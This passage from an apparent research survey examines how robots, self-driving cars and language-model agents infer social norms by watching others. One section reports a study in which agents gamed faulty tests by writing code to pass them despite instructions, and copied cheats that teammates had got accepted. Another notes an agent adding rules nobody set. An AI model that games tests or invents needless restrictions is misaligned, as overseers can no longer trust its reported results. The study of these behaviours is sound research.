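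In the television example, 27 percent of people would take the long way without a rule, and everyone would take it under a strict rule that removes the short way. Each detour is therefore 3.7 times as likely with the rule as without it, and three detours are 51 times as likely. Oldenburg and Tan's one-point penalty gave a factor of only 1.86 per detour, because it allowed for people who break the rule. The strict version learns faster, but if a single visitor cuts across in front of the television, the rule's probability drops to zero and stays there.

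When there are many possible prohibitions, the method discards any that a demonstrator violated. For each of the rest, it calculates the probability that people would have taken a route it forbids if they had been free to, and it picks the prohibition with the highest probability. It adds this prohibition, recalculates and repeats. It doesn't always find the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that the prohibitions it picks rule out at least about 63 percent as much probability as the best set of the same size.

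The method also needs a rule for when to stop adding prohibitions, because otherwise the most likely explanation is always that everything nobody did is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry stop when another prohibition would barely improve the fit. Methods of this kind look for the smallest set of constraints that best explains the data, according to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

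In a simulated grid with 100 demonstrations, the method found most of the hidden constraints. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which was the right result because hardly anyone heading for the goal would have moved that way even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lax stopping rule, the method produced many false constraints.

Scobee and Sastry also tested their method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They first estimated what the walkers wanted from recordings of people crossing the same space when it was empty. The method then detected the obstacle from the detours, although it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three that were clear. A robot could learn a norm the same way if it could observe people in a comparable room where the norm didn't apply, but it would usually have to guess what people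 wanted instead.

The method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so it cannot learn most of the norms in this report. At Berkeley's quiet stop signs, for example, a single driver rolling through would prevent it from learning that drivers should stop.

### Constraints shared by people with different goals

A norm usually applies to people with many different goals. The closest match among these methods is therefore the one in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, which infers a single constraint from experts doing different tasks. In its kitchen example, nobody should break the plates, whether they are making toast or washing up.

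The method works like a game between two players. The first player seeks the behaviour that earns the most reward on each task without violating the current constraint. The second changes the constraint to penalise this behaviour as much as possible compared with the experts'. If the first player finds a shortcut that earns more reward but that no expert took, the second player forbids it. They alternate until the learner can do as well as the experts without being any less safe.

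The test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with ten possible goals. The robot could walk through the walls but was penalized for doing so, and the experts avoided them. Given all ten sets of demonstrations, the learner recovered the walls' approximate positions. Given only one set, it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them did not work either.

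A robot that watches only visitors walking to the armchairs may likewise conclude that the rest of the room is off limits. Even a robot that watches people on several errands may not see enough to identify a constraint exactly, but the paper also proves a weaker guarantee. If new tasks resemble the old ones, a learner that has watched experts do enough tasks will be nearly as safe as the experts on average. Because the guarantee covers only the average, the robot could still endanger someone on an unusual day.

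The method still requires each person's goal as an input, and bystanders seldom state their goals. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, remove this requirement. They compare the problem to city driving, where some drivers are cautious and others aggressive, but the same limits apply to all. Their method alternates between estimating which type of person produced each route, inferring what each type prefers, and adding a shared constraint if it makes the whole set of routes more likely.

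The test used a grid of 36 squares and 20 unlabelled routes, half from walkers who liked grass and half from walkers who liked rocks. The method correctly inferred that water was forbidden to both types. It also wrongly classed as forbidden several ordinary squares that no one had visited. Two types of walker were evidently too few to cover the grid. A robot learning from people's routes through a care home at a quiet time of day could easily make the same mistake.

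### Other goals and other bodies

Most of these methods assume that someone has demonstrated the agent's own task, usually well. Bystanders don't provide such demonstrations. A delivery driver doesn't show a self-driving taxi how to reach the taxi's destination, and a visitor on foot doesn't show a wheeled robot how to turn.

*PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) addresses the difference in goals. Its agent observes others whose aims and skills it doesn't know and who have no reason to teach it. One example is a car surrounded by human drivers with different destinations.

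The method splits every agent's reward into shared *features* and individual *weights*. It has to discover the features itself. One feature might be getting close to another car, which a hurried driver and a nervous one would weight differently. For each agent it watches, the learner estimates how much of every feature that agent will accumulate if it keeps behaving as it does now. These estimates are called the agent's *successor features*. Multiplying them by a set of weights gives the value of that behavior to someone with those weights.

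The learner first finds forecasts and weights that explain each agent's choices, then adjusts the shared features to be consistent with the forecasts. It also learns its own weights from the rewards it receives. To choose an action, it uses these weights to evaluate its own way of behaving and every other it has observed, then follows the best. It can therefore imitate a stretch of good driving by someone with a different destination. If nobody's behaviour is useful, it falls back on ordinary reinforcement learning.

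This lets a newcomer learn skills from bystanders, but it doesn't make the newcomer follow their norms. Suppose every driver in Pittsburgh lets the first oncoming car turn left. The method might discover a feature for cutting off that car and find that every driver gives it a strongly negative weight. But the newcomer's weight on that feature comes from its own reward. If its designers didn't know about the Pittsburgh left, the newcomer would learn to recognise the discourtesy without learning to avoid it. Constraint inference could help it learn to do so, because the method searches for what everyone avoids regardless of their goals.

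Learning from agents with different bodies is a separate problem. Filos and colleagues assume that all the agents choose from the same set of actions, which is roughly true of cars but not of robots and people. In PEMIRL's experiment with a damaged robot, a goal inferred from one body guided another. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, likewise describe a method that generalises across systems that move in different ways. It generates routes that would have met the demonstrators' objectives better than the ones they took, and treats those routes as unsafe. But the method requires a model of how each system moves and the objective each demonstrator was trying to minimise.

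Even a correctly inferred constraint may not apply to a different body. Visitors may squeeze between two armchairs without anyone objecting, while a heavy robot in the same gap would alarm the people sitting there. The robot can't learn this by watching visitors, however many it sees.

### A car that updates itself on the road

Engineers can also use maps and traffic data to adapt a driving system to a city before deploying it there. However, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* that local driving culture is hard to capture this way. A car that keeps learning after deployment can at least observe the local drivers.

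In *OEL-AD*, Jin, Qian and colleagues (2025) designed a driving system that updates itself without human labels. Like many others, it proposes several possible paths for the car and gives each a probability. If one path is clearly best, the system carries on as usual. If the probabilities are spread out, the system treats this as a sign that the surroundings may be unfamiliar and updates itself.

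The system measures the spread by *entropy*, the sum of −p log p over the path probabilities p. Three equally likely paths have an entropy of 1.10, while probabilities of 90, 5 and 5 percent give 0.39. Engineers can set the threshold by measuring the system's average entropy in places it has already learned.

When the entropy exceeds the threshold, the system selects the 35 road users and objects that most influence its plan. It waits until the next moment, then averages the squared distances between the positions it had predicted for them and the positions it observes. It then takes a very small gradient descent step to adjust the parts that detect objects and predict their movement. The part that plans the car's own path stays the same but works from better predictions.

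Jin and colleagues used recordings from Singapore and Boston, training the system on one city and testing it on the other. The table compares the system with and without updates, for paths planned three seconds ahead.

| Measure | Singapore to Boston, without updates | With updates | Boston to Singapore, without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human driver's path (m) | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
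| Collision rate (%) | 0.459 | 0.377 | 0.797 | 0.753 |

The collision rate fell by about 18 percent in Boston and 6 percent in Singapore, while object detection barely changed. These gains are small, and the other cars were recordings that could not react to the system. Jin and colleagues also note that nothing prevents the system from forgetting what it learned before, which could be a problem for a car that returns to its home city.

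The system learns what other road users will probably do next, but not which conduct is permitted. At a stop sign where most drivers roll through, it would get better at predicting that they roll, and the planner could use this to avoid hitting them. However, the update treats a lawful stop, a courtesy and a dangerous violation alike, as positions to predict.

The trigger has a related weakness, because entropy shows when the system hesitates between plans, but a newcomer can be confidently wrong. A car that always sets off when the light turns green may have low entropy in Pittsburgh and so never start an update. Even if it did start one, a honk from a driver it had cut off would not affect the update, which measures only where the other cars went.

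## Copying the crowd, and when the crowd misleads

Suppose a car's designers left out the rule about making way for ambulances. When the drivers ahead all move into the right-hand lane, a Bayesian learner cannot infer why, because the correct explanation isn't among its candidates. One passing ambulance is also very little data for inverse reinforcement learning. But the car can still copy the other drivers and change lanes without an explanation.

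In *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, Landolfi and Dragan (2018) built a simulated car on this idea. They considered having the car treat other drivers' swerves as evidence of a hidden obstacle, but thought it would be hard to list every possible hidden cause in advance. Their car therefore copies the drivers around it if they agree closely enough, and doesn't try to infer a norm, a goal or an obstacle.

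### A penalty for departing from the group

The car starts with an ordinary planner, which scores possible movements by a weighted sum of features such as keeping to a lane, staying on the road and avoiding other cars. Landolfi and Dragan estimated the weights by inverse reinforcement learning from example drives in a simulator. At every moment, the planner finds the sequence of steering and acceleration with the highest total score over a short period ahead, carries out the first step and plans again.

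The crowd-following version subtracts a penalty if the car's next step differs from what other cars are doing. It measures several *social features*, which describe how another car's position or heading changes from one moment to the next. Some record only the direction of movement, so a fast car and a slow car that swerve the same way still count as matching.

The car compares itself with three overlapping groups: cars that have passed through its current position at any time, cars in its lane now, and all cars nearby now. It needs more than one group because drivers may behave alike only in one place. For example, every car in the left lane may swerve at the same spot while cars in the right lane continue as usual.

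The planner then maximises

Σ_t θ·φ(x_t, u_t) − β Σ_i Σ_j d(μ_ij, ψ_i) / σ²_ij

The first sum is the ordinary reward, with weights θ and features φ of the car's state x and controls u. In the penalty, μ_ij is the average of social feature i in group j, σ²_ij is its variance, and ψ_i is the same feature of the car's own next step. The function d measures the distance between the car and the group average, and β weights the whole penalty. Dividing by the variance makes the penalty larger when the group's behavior is more uniform.

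For example, suppose the speed limit is 65 miles per hour, d is the squared difference and β is 1. Three cars are travelling at 74, 75 and 76. Their average is 75 and their variance is 1, so a car that stays at 65 receives a penalty of 10²/1, or 100. If the three cars were travelling at 65, 75 and 85, the average would be the same but the variance would be 100, so the penalty would be only 1.

The car weighs this penalty against its ordinary reward, which is highest at the speed limit. If that reward falls by a quarter of the squared difference from 65, the best speed is 73 with the tight group, close to the group's speed, and 65.4 with the loose one, barely above the limit.

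The formula accounts for how closely the cars agree but not for how many there are. Three cars have the same influence as thirty with the same average and variance. If the cars agree exactly, the variance is zero and the penalty becomes infinite, so a working version would need a minimum variance.

### Three successes and a wrong exit

Landolfi and Dragan compared the two planners in four simulated scenes, using the same settings throughout. In one scene, a stalled car blocked the lane, but the robot car couldn't see it. The ordinary planner crashed into it, while the crowd-following planner swerved because all the other cars had swerved there. The same behaviour could help a car avoid ice or a closed lane that its sensors miss.

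When an ambulance approached in the far left lane, the crowd-following car moved right with the human drivers, while the ordinary car failed to yield. When everyone else drove slightly above the speed limit, the crowd-following car sped up too, but it never quite matched their speed because its original reward still favoured the limit.

In the last scene, the car wrongly followed three others off the motorway. They were all in a lane that became an exit, but the car's own fastest route was to stay on the motorway.

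The ambulance is the clearest case of a norm among these scenes. The drivers swerved to avoid an obstacle and took the exit because of their destination. The formula treats all of these as agreement. It also doesn't give the car a rule that it could apply at the next junction.

Landolfi and Dragan also tested whether the robot car could ignore irrelevant behaviour. When the other cars drove erratically, it drove almost exactly as the ordinary planner would. When they changed lanes in different ways but kept the same speed, it copied only the speed. The researchers then added random variation to the paths of the cars swerving around the stalled vehicle. The robot car coped with small variations, but when the paths differed too much, it no longer detected the swerve and crashed. A crowd that avoids a hazard in several different ways may not help this car.

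The method would also have trouble with conventions that depend on circumstances. In the Pittsburgh left, the first driver in the queue waits, while a driver who arrives later in the green phase goes straight through. Both belong to the same group because they pass through the same position. Their speeds would vary so widely that the car would hardly copy either of them. The method would need separate groups for the start of the green phase and the rest, but a designer who knew to create those groups would already know about the convention.

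### What passengers thought

Landolfi and Dragan showed participants (12, judging by the statistics) videos of both cars in all four scenes. The participants rated each car on 11 questions about matters such as safety, embarrassment and frustration. The crowd-following car did better on every scale, for both passengers and other drivers, which wasn't surprising since the ordinary car had crashed.

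A second study, apparently also with 12 people, left out the stalled car. The advantage in perceived safety shrank, but the social advantage stayed about the same. 83 percent of participants would rather ride in the crowd-follower, and 91 percent would rather share the road with it, which would be ten and eleven people out of 12. One participant wanted to ride in the ordinary car but share the road with the crowd-follower.

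These participants preferred the crowd-following car even though the wrong exit was the last thing they saw before giving their overall opinion. But they were only watching short videos, so the mistake didn't make any of them late. They were also comparing it with a car that blocked an ambulance, so the result doesn't show whether people would prefer a crowd-following car to one that knew the rule.

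Landolfi and Dragan acknowledge the limits of their simulation. Their cars moved as simple points, and the robot had the exact positions of the others and planned only a short way ahead. They chose β to make the effect noticeable and had no principled way of setting it. They also regard the method as temporary, because there will be fewer human drivers to follow as self-driving cars become more common.

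### The police traffic break

An incident in California shows where copying the crowd might help. On November 6, 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while it cleared debris, a routine manoeuvre called a traffic break. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a driverless Waymo taxi approached the stopped cars, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers moved their cars to close the gap. The taxi never got past them and eventually moved back into the lane of stopped traffic.

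Five days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The company then paused freeway rides in all its markets, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), a department spokesperson attributes the finding of an "imminent hazard" to Waymo's cars repeatedly entering active construction zones. Three had entered one such closure on U.S. Route 101 the day before the traffic break, which was not the stated reason for the ban.

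Landolfi and Dragan's penalty would probably have kept the taxi waiting in line on Interstate 280, even if the car didn't know what a traffic break was. The human drivers around it had all stopped, so the variance of their speeds was close to zero and the penalty for moving would have been very large.

But the same penalty would hold a car behind vehicles that had stopped for no good reason. Potter mentions a passenger who reported being stuck behind a cluster of Waymos for 50 minutes. A crowd-following car that joined such a queue would wait too, because every car ahead of it had stopped.

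The construction closure on Route 101 is a more worrying example. Nothing in the reports suggests that the three Waymos copied one another, and cars from the same company could make the same mistake independently because they run similar software. But a crowd-following car behind them would have seen three vehicles treat the road as open. Cars with the same software are also likely to drive more alike than people do, and the formula gives more weight to groups whose behavior varies less, so a car using it would tend to follow a fleet more closely than it would follow human drivers.

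### Agreement by coincidence

The drivers in the exit scene agreed because they had chosen that lane to leave the motorway, so their agreement is very weak evidence of what a driver with another destination should do. The winter coats in Pittsburgh are an example of the same problem.

Agreement can also arise by chance, and this happens more often the more features a car compares. Suppose it checks five features in each of three groups, and each of these 15 comparisons has a 5 percent chance of showing close agreement by accident. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false agreement would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54 percent. The real groups overlap, so the figure would differ. Landolfi and Dragan acknowledge the problem, writing that with enough features "there will always be something to follow".

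### Learners that settle on pointless norms

A crowd can also agree because its members are copying one another. Oldenburg and Tan tested this in their simulated village by removing the experienced agents. This left three learners, one in each role, and none started out believing in any particular norm. They used the same Bayesian method as before, but tried out norms they were unsure of instead of waiting until they were 95 percent sure. Every 15 steps, each learner drew a new set of norms at random, with a higher chance of picking norms it considered more likely, and followed that set until the next draw.

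This creates a feedback loop. If one learner happens to draw a rule against moving while facing east, it stands still whenever it faces that way. The others see this and give the rule a slightly higher probability, which makes them more likely to draw it themselves. When they do, the first learner treats their behaviour as evidence for the rule.

After 300 steps, the learners had come to agree on a set of norms without any sanctions, but many were pointless. A ban on moving when the river was more than 55 percent dirty emerged in about 61 percent of the 13 runs, and a ban on moving while facing east emerged in about 46 percent. A more useful rule, requiring the "egalitarian" agent to clean the river, also emerged in about 61 percent.

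Oldenburg and Tan attribute the pointless norms to the built-in penalty for breaking any norm an agent believes in, which can sustain even harmful norms. They expect better results from agents that consider whether a norm is worth following. They also cite research suggesting that pointless norms can help to stabilise a system of norms. That benefit would matter little in a care home, where several robots left alone in a corridor at night could teach one another to stop at a doorway for no reason. A robot that arrived the next morning would see what looked like an established local rule.

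### Cheating in agent swarms

Copying can even spread behavior that every agent has been told to avoid. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies this in software agents built on large language models. *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, about 16,000 of which ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

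Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a file that showed their teammates' code from the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it had not. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in this file, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

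In the first round, when the file was still empty and there was nothing to copy, 33 percent of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Among single agents that received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and did not receive the sentence.

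A single example was enough to cause most of the later copying. The table shows what percentage of agents cheated after seeing different numbers of accepted cheats.

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Models therefore vary a good deal in how readily they follow a bad crowd, and Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this.

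Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. When an AI reviewer replaced the automatic labels in Vaid's experiment, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. In Cranefield and colleagues' simulation of travellers, a sanction was very strong evidence that a norm existed, but Vaid's agents already knew the rule, so they learned nothing new about what was permitted from seeing the code rejected. They did see a way to pass the test. Agents also seem to treat acceptance as permission, since they copied the same code far more often when the file labelled it accepted.

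Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. Cheating rose from 11 percent of the remaining agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. In teams of 256 with an empty file, only 2 of 159 agents cheated, so group size wasn't the cause.

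These agents had a stronger reason to copy than most cars or robots would, because no honest solution could pass the test, whereas a car at a stop sign can always stop. The habit also didn't always last. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. In another experiment, however, agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty file.

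### People who adapt to the machine

Even an entirely human crowd can mislead a robot, because people behave differently around robots. A visitor in the care home may step aside for the robot out of politeness or because it looks heavy. If every visitor does so, the robot could infer that people in this building always give way to whoever is coming down the corridor. It would then wrongly predict that a resident with a walking frame will step aside too.

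Drivers might also take advantage of a cautious car. Suppose 30 percent of drivers cut in front of human drivers, but 80 percent cut in front of a self-driving taxi because they know it will brake. A taxi that learned only from its own encounters would wrongly learn that cutting in was normal local behaviour. If it responded by leaving larger gaps, even more drivers would cut in, which would reinforce the error. If it learned to leave no gap at all, drivers who expected it to brake could hit it.

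*Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles* (Dong, van Arem and Farah, 2025) defines socially compliant driving partly as behaving predictably and meeting the expectations of other road users. Doing both can be hard for an adaptive car, because people also form expectations about the car itself. One pedestrian quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) liked Waymos better when they strictly followed traffic laws. Someone who has learned to step out in front of a car because it always stops could be in danger if the car starts to drive like everyone else.

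A robot can partly correct for this by watching how people treat one another when it is not involved. In the example above, the taxi would find that only 30 percent of drivers cut in front of other people. The taxi could use the difference between 30 and 80 percent to work out how much drivers were reacting to its presence. This works less well in a small room, where everyone can see the robot all the time.

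### Choosing whom to copy

A learner's most direct defence against machines that copy one another is to give them less weight. If ten taxis run the same software, the learner should treat their agreement as close to a single observation. In Landolfi and Dragan's formula, this would mean leaving the taxis out when calculating the variance, or counting the fleet as one car.

Landolfi and Dragan suggest that it might be good for a self-driving car to follow other self-driving cars when they aren't communicating directly. This makes sense for hazards, since a self-driving taxi that swerves ahead may have detected something in the road, and its sensors may be better placed to do so. But its behaviour is poor evidence of what people in the town expect of one another, so a car could follow the taxi around a possible obstacle without treating the swerve as a norm. The car would still have to recognise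 which vehicles are driving themselves, which is easy with a marked taxi and harder with a private car that has driver assistance switched on.

Human observers need to be independent too. Three drivers who reach the same junction on different days are better evidence of a local rule than three in a queue, who may all brake because the first one did. Requiring the drivers to have different destinations would also have prevented the wrong exit, since everyone in that lane was leaving the motorway. A learner should also disregard behaviour that others may have picked up from it, or it will confirm its own guesses, as the learners in the simulated village did.

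These precautions would make more sense for norms than for emergencies. A car that waited for independent evidence before making way for an ambulance would block the road. To avoid this, the car could copy a brief manoeuvre immediately if the manoeuvre is safe even when the crowd is wrong. It would still require more evidence before adopting a lasting habit.

A fleet that shares what it learns needs a further check, because one car's mistake could spread to every car. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without them. In a separate test with teams, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning if the code carried no label, but 82 percent did if the file had already marked it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that warnings reach a team before the system accepts the work. For a taxi fleet, this would mean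 having someone review a new habit before the other cars receive it.

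## What language-model agents learn from watching others

Unlike Vaid's agents, a newly deployed agent has to work out the rule for itself. Agents built on large language models might be well suited to this because they can state a guess in words and don't need a ready-made list of candidate norms. Li and colleagues built NormGym to test how well such agents work out norms.

*Normative competence*, a term from Gillian Hadfield and co-authors, is an agent's ability to notice sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust both its own conduct and what it sanctions in others. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that as autonomous agents such as self-driving cars take over human roles, they may strain human norms and eventually break them. Competence doesn't guarantee good conduct, however, because an agent that can predict sanctions could also work out when it can break a rule unnoticed.

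NormGym covers only part of this ability, because the newcomer can't sanction anyone. People seem to learn how to sanction by watching too. According to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, people change how they punish violations after seeing how others do it.

### A café with one hidden rule

NormGym is a simulated grid world with ten layouts, including a bank and a library, but the newcomer learns only in a café. It shares the café with five to nine scripted agents, whose shirt colours show which of three groups they belong to. The newcomer has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving, and at each step it either moves one square or waits.

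One hidden norm applies to every agent. Agents can break it, but any that do get a red X for one step. If the newcomer breaks it, it also loses 20 points, as much as it earns for reaching both goals. At least one scripted agent ignores the norm during the learning phase, so the newcomer has a chance to see another agent's violation.

The 50 possible norms fall into four groups. Twelve concern access, such as a ban on leaving through the left door. Eleven concern procedure, such as never moving on two turns in a row. Sixteen prescribe the shape of the queue at the counter, such as a bend or a zigzag. The last eleven allocate shared space, for example by giving each group its own seating area.

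At every step, the newcomer records its belief about the norm and its confidence in that belief. After 200 steps, Li and colleagues freeze the belief and test the newcomer in six new episodes, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar layout. In each episode the shortest route breaks the norm, because otherwise the newcomer might comply by luck.

The main measure is *joint success*, which requires the newcomer to reach both goals without any violations. Li and colleagues also trained ordinary reinforcement learners for a million steps on each norm. One version, trained without penalties for violations and collisions, completed every task in the café but achieved joint success in only 6.7 percent of episodes. When trained with the penalties, it spent 55 percent of its steps waiting, its task score fell to 10.7 percent, and joint success rose only to 8 percent.

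### Why the rules are silly

The norms are deliberately arbitrary, such as a rule that customers in this café must queue in a zigzag. Language models are trained on a lot of text about queues and table manners, so a model that followed a familiar custom might be reproducing its training data rather than learning from the others it watched. The training data is much less likely to include the zigzag rule.

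Researchers call a norm a "silly rule" if groups enforce it even though it has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Rules about what colour to wear to a funeral are an example. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) found that a silly rule can even help a group.

Their agents learned by trial and error to forage among 24 kinds of berry, one of which was poisonous. The poison took effect only after 100 steps, and then cut the value of each further berry from 4 points to 1. Groups without rules never learned to avoid it. In a second set of groups, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. It changed how an agent looked to the others, who could then gain 15 points by punishing it, while the offender lost 35. A third set of groups also had a taboo against a harmless berry.

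The groups with the extra taboo were better at avoiding the poison and less likely to relapse into punishing agents that had done nothing wrong. Köster and colleagues think the extra taboo, though silly, helped by giving the agents more practice at enforcement. But the taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle stages of learning. The simulation also marked the offenders, so no agent had to infer what the rules were.

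The experiment also suggests why a newcomer shouldn't ignore rules that look pointless. Breaking either taboo brought the same punishment, so agents couldn't tell from it which berry was dangerous. An agent that obeyed only the rules it understood would have kept eating the poisonous berry.

### How well the models did

The table shows joint success in percent. All columns except the last refer to the café.

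| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Queues | Allocation | All norms | All norms, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human result for each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

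Claude Opus 5 did best, with joint success in 83 of 150 café episodes. None of the four smaller open models got above 4 percent. Opus 5 had little trouble with the errands themselves, with a task score of 95.7 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol gained almost 47 points when Li and colleagues told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not having learned the norm.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost only three or four points in unfamiliar layouts, which suggests that when they succeeded, they had learned a rule and not just a safe route through the café. Opus 5 was far better at queues and GPT-5.6 Sol at allocation, so which model would fit in better may depend on local customs.

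Li and colleagues' human score of 88 percent counts only the best result for each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, so each norm had about four attempts. The models had no such advantage. The human score is evidence that people can learn the norms, and they may still be better at this than Opus 5, but comparing 88 percent with Opus 5's 55.3 percent doesn't establish it.

### Learning mostly from their own mistakes

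Li and colleagues tracked what the newcomers were learning by having GPT-5.6 Sol compare each stated belief with the true norm and score it from 1 to 7. The model scored 70,000 beliefs, including its own. Thirty human raters checked a sample of 300 scores and agreed with about 70 percent of them.

The newcomer's beliefs improved most after its own violations, less after it saw another agent's violation, and hardly at all after it saw agents comply. Most human participants, by contrast, reported relying on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations. A car or care robot that learned mainly from its own violations would have to break norms in order to learn them.

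In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other agents make 173 such moves without a sanction. It kept the belief until it received a penalty for one of its own moves.

Every violation in NormGym is punished, so a single unpunished move was enough to refute the belief. The newcomer may not have been sure of this, but even if it had assumed that only 5 percent of violations are punished, the chance of 173 in a row going unpunished would have been 0.95¹⁷³, or about one in 7,000.

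The design of the agents may explain part of this. The prompt described the newcomer's own sanctions in words, while other agents' sanctions appeared as a red X in the picture. The newcomer's memory also held only the last ten steps in full. Still, the 173 moves happened at about three per step, so its memory would have contained around 30 of them at any time.

More time didn't help much either. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps, then largely levelled off while still incomplete or wrong. The newcomers kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions for the rest of the 200 steps, but learned little more.

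### Agents that count every unpunished act

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents, by contrast, learn from their shared record of sanctions. Each trains a *classifier*, a network that estimates the probability Ψ that the group would punish the agent in view. The record gains an entry whenever one agent is close enough to punish another, with z = 1 if it does and z = 0 if it holds back. Training makes the average of this error as small as possible:

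−z log Ψ − (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ)

If the classifier gives punishment a probability of 90 percent and no punishment follows, the error is 2.3, compared with 0.1 if it had given 10 percent. A lack of punishment therefore counts as approval, and a classifier that shared GPT-5.6 Sol's mistaken belief would have received 173 corrections. The agents also earn a small reward for punishing what their classifier predicts the group would punish, and lose some reward for punishing anything else.

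Groups did better when their agents could learn from the whole record than when each agent learned only from the sanctions it saw itself, as a lone car would. Even groups with this more limited learning did better than groups with no classifier.

But this method has trouble when everybody follows a norm. Nobody gets punished for the forbidden act, so the classifier may stop labeling the act as forbidden. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped updating the classifier after 50 million steps, because otherwise the group's rewards rose early and then fell. That would work poorly for a robot that has to keep up with changing norms. A newcomer to a town where people follow the rules would also see few sanctions, whereas NormGym supplies a rule-breaker.

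A group can also enforce a norm that none of its members would have chosen. In one of the simulated worlds, half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green, but some groups settled on blue. If a few agents happened to plant blue early, the others learned to approve of it and punish deviations. A newcomer that learned from those sanctions would infer the norm correctly, but would be wrong to conclude that anyone preferred blue berries.

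### Rules mixed with quirks

NormGym makes sanctions unusually easy to read, since they are public, immediate and never mistaken. The norm doesn't change, and the other agents follow scripts. In a real care home, a resident might frown ten minutes later, or say nothing and avoid the robot from then on.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested withholding reasoning as a sanction. A newcomer joins two other language-model agents that debate difficult exam questions. The two share their reasoning with the newcomer only if its message follows a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Otherwise they reply "No response." without explaining why.

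The newcomer rarely followed the norm if it had only a record of its last ten debates to learn from, even when it ran on a Claude Sonnet model. It did much better with an extra component that edited its messages to fit the group. In some versions, this component first described the norm in words, and in one it compared the others' messages with those that had received no reply.

The newcomer also copied habits that nobody enforced. Wynn and colleagues gave the other agents personal quirks, and the better a newcomer followed the norm, the more of these quirks it tended to copy. In one case, the norm was to include a particular symbol, but the rule that the newcomer's component wrote down also required a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish", which were all quirks. Newcomers whose components took sanctions into account copied somewhat fewer quirks, but they still copied some.

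In another test, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents quirks that used up many of those words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every model, although a newcomer that understood the norm could have followed it without writing the sonnet. Wynn and colleagues cite research that found preschool children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside.

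Li and colleagues' own test of irrelevant behaviour was more encouraging. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the scripted agents an extra habit unrelated to the norm, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100 percent on six of the eight. It did worse on the other two, both of which banned the use of a door. In one of these, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and giving way, and missed the ban.

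This was a fairly easy test, because it included only norms the model had already mastered. In the main experiment, by contrast, about 43 percent of the rules Opus 5 stated in its final beliefs had no basis in the norm or the instructions. For one queueing norm, it described the queue correctly but added a required exit route and several areas to keep out of.

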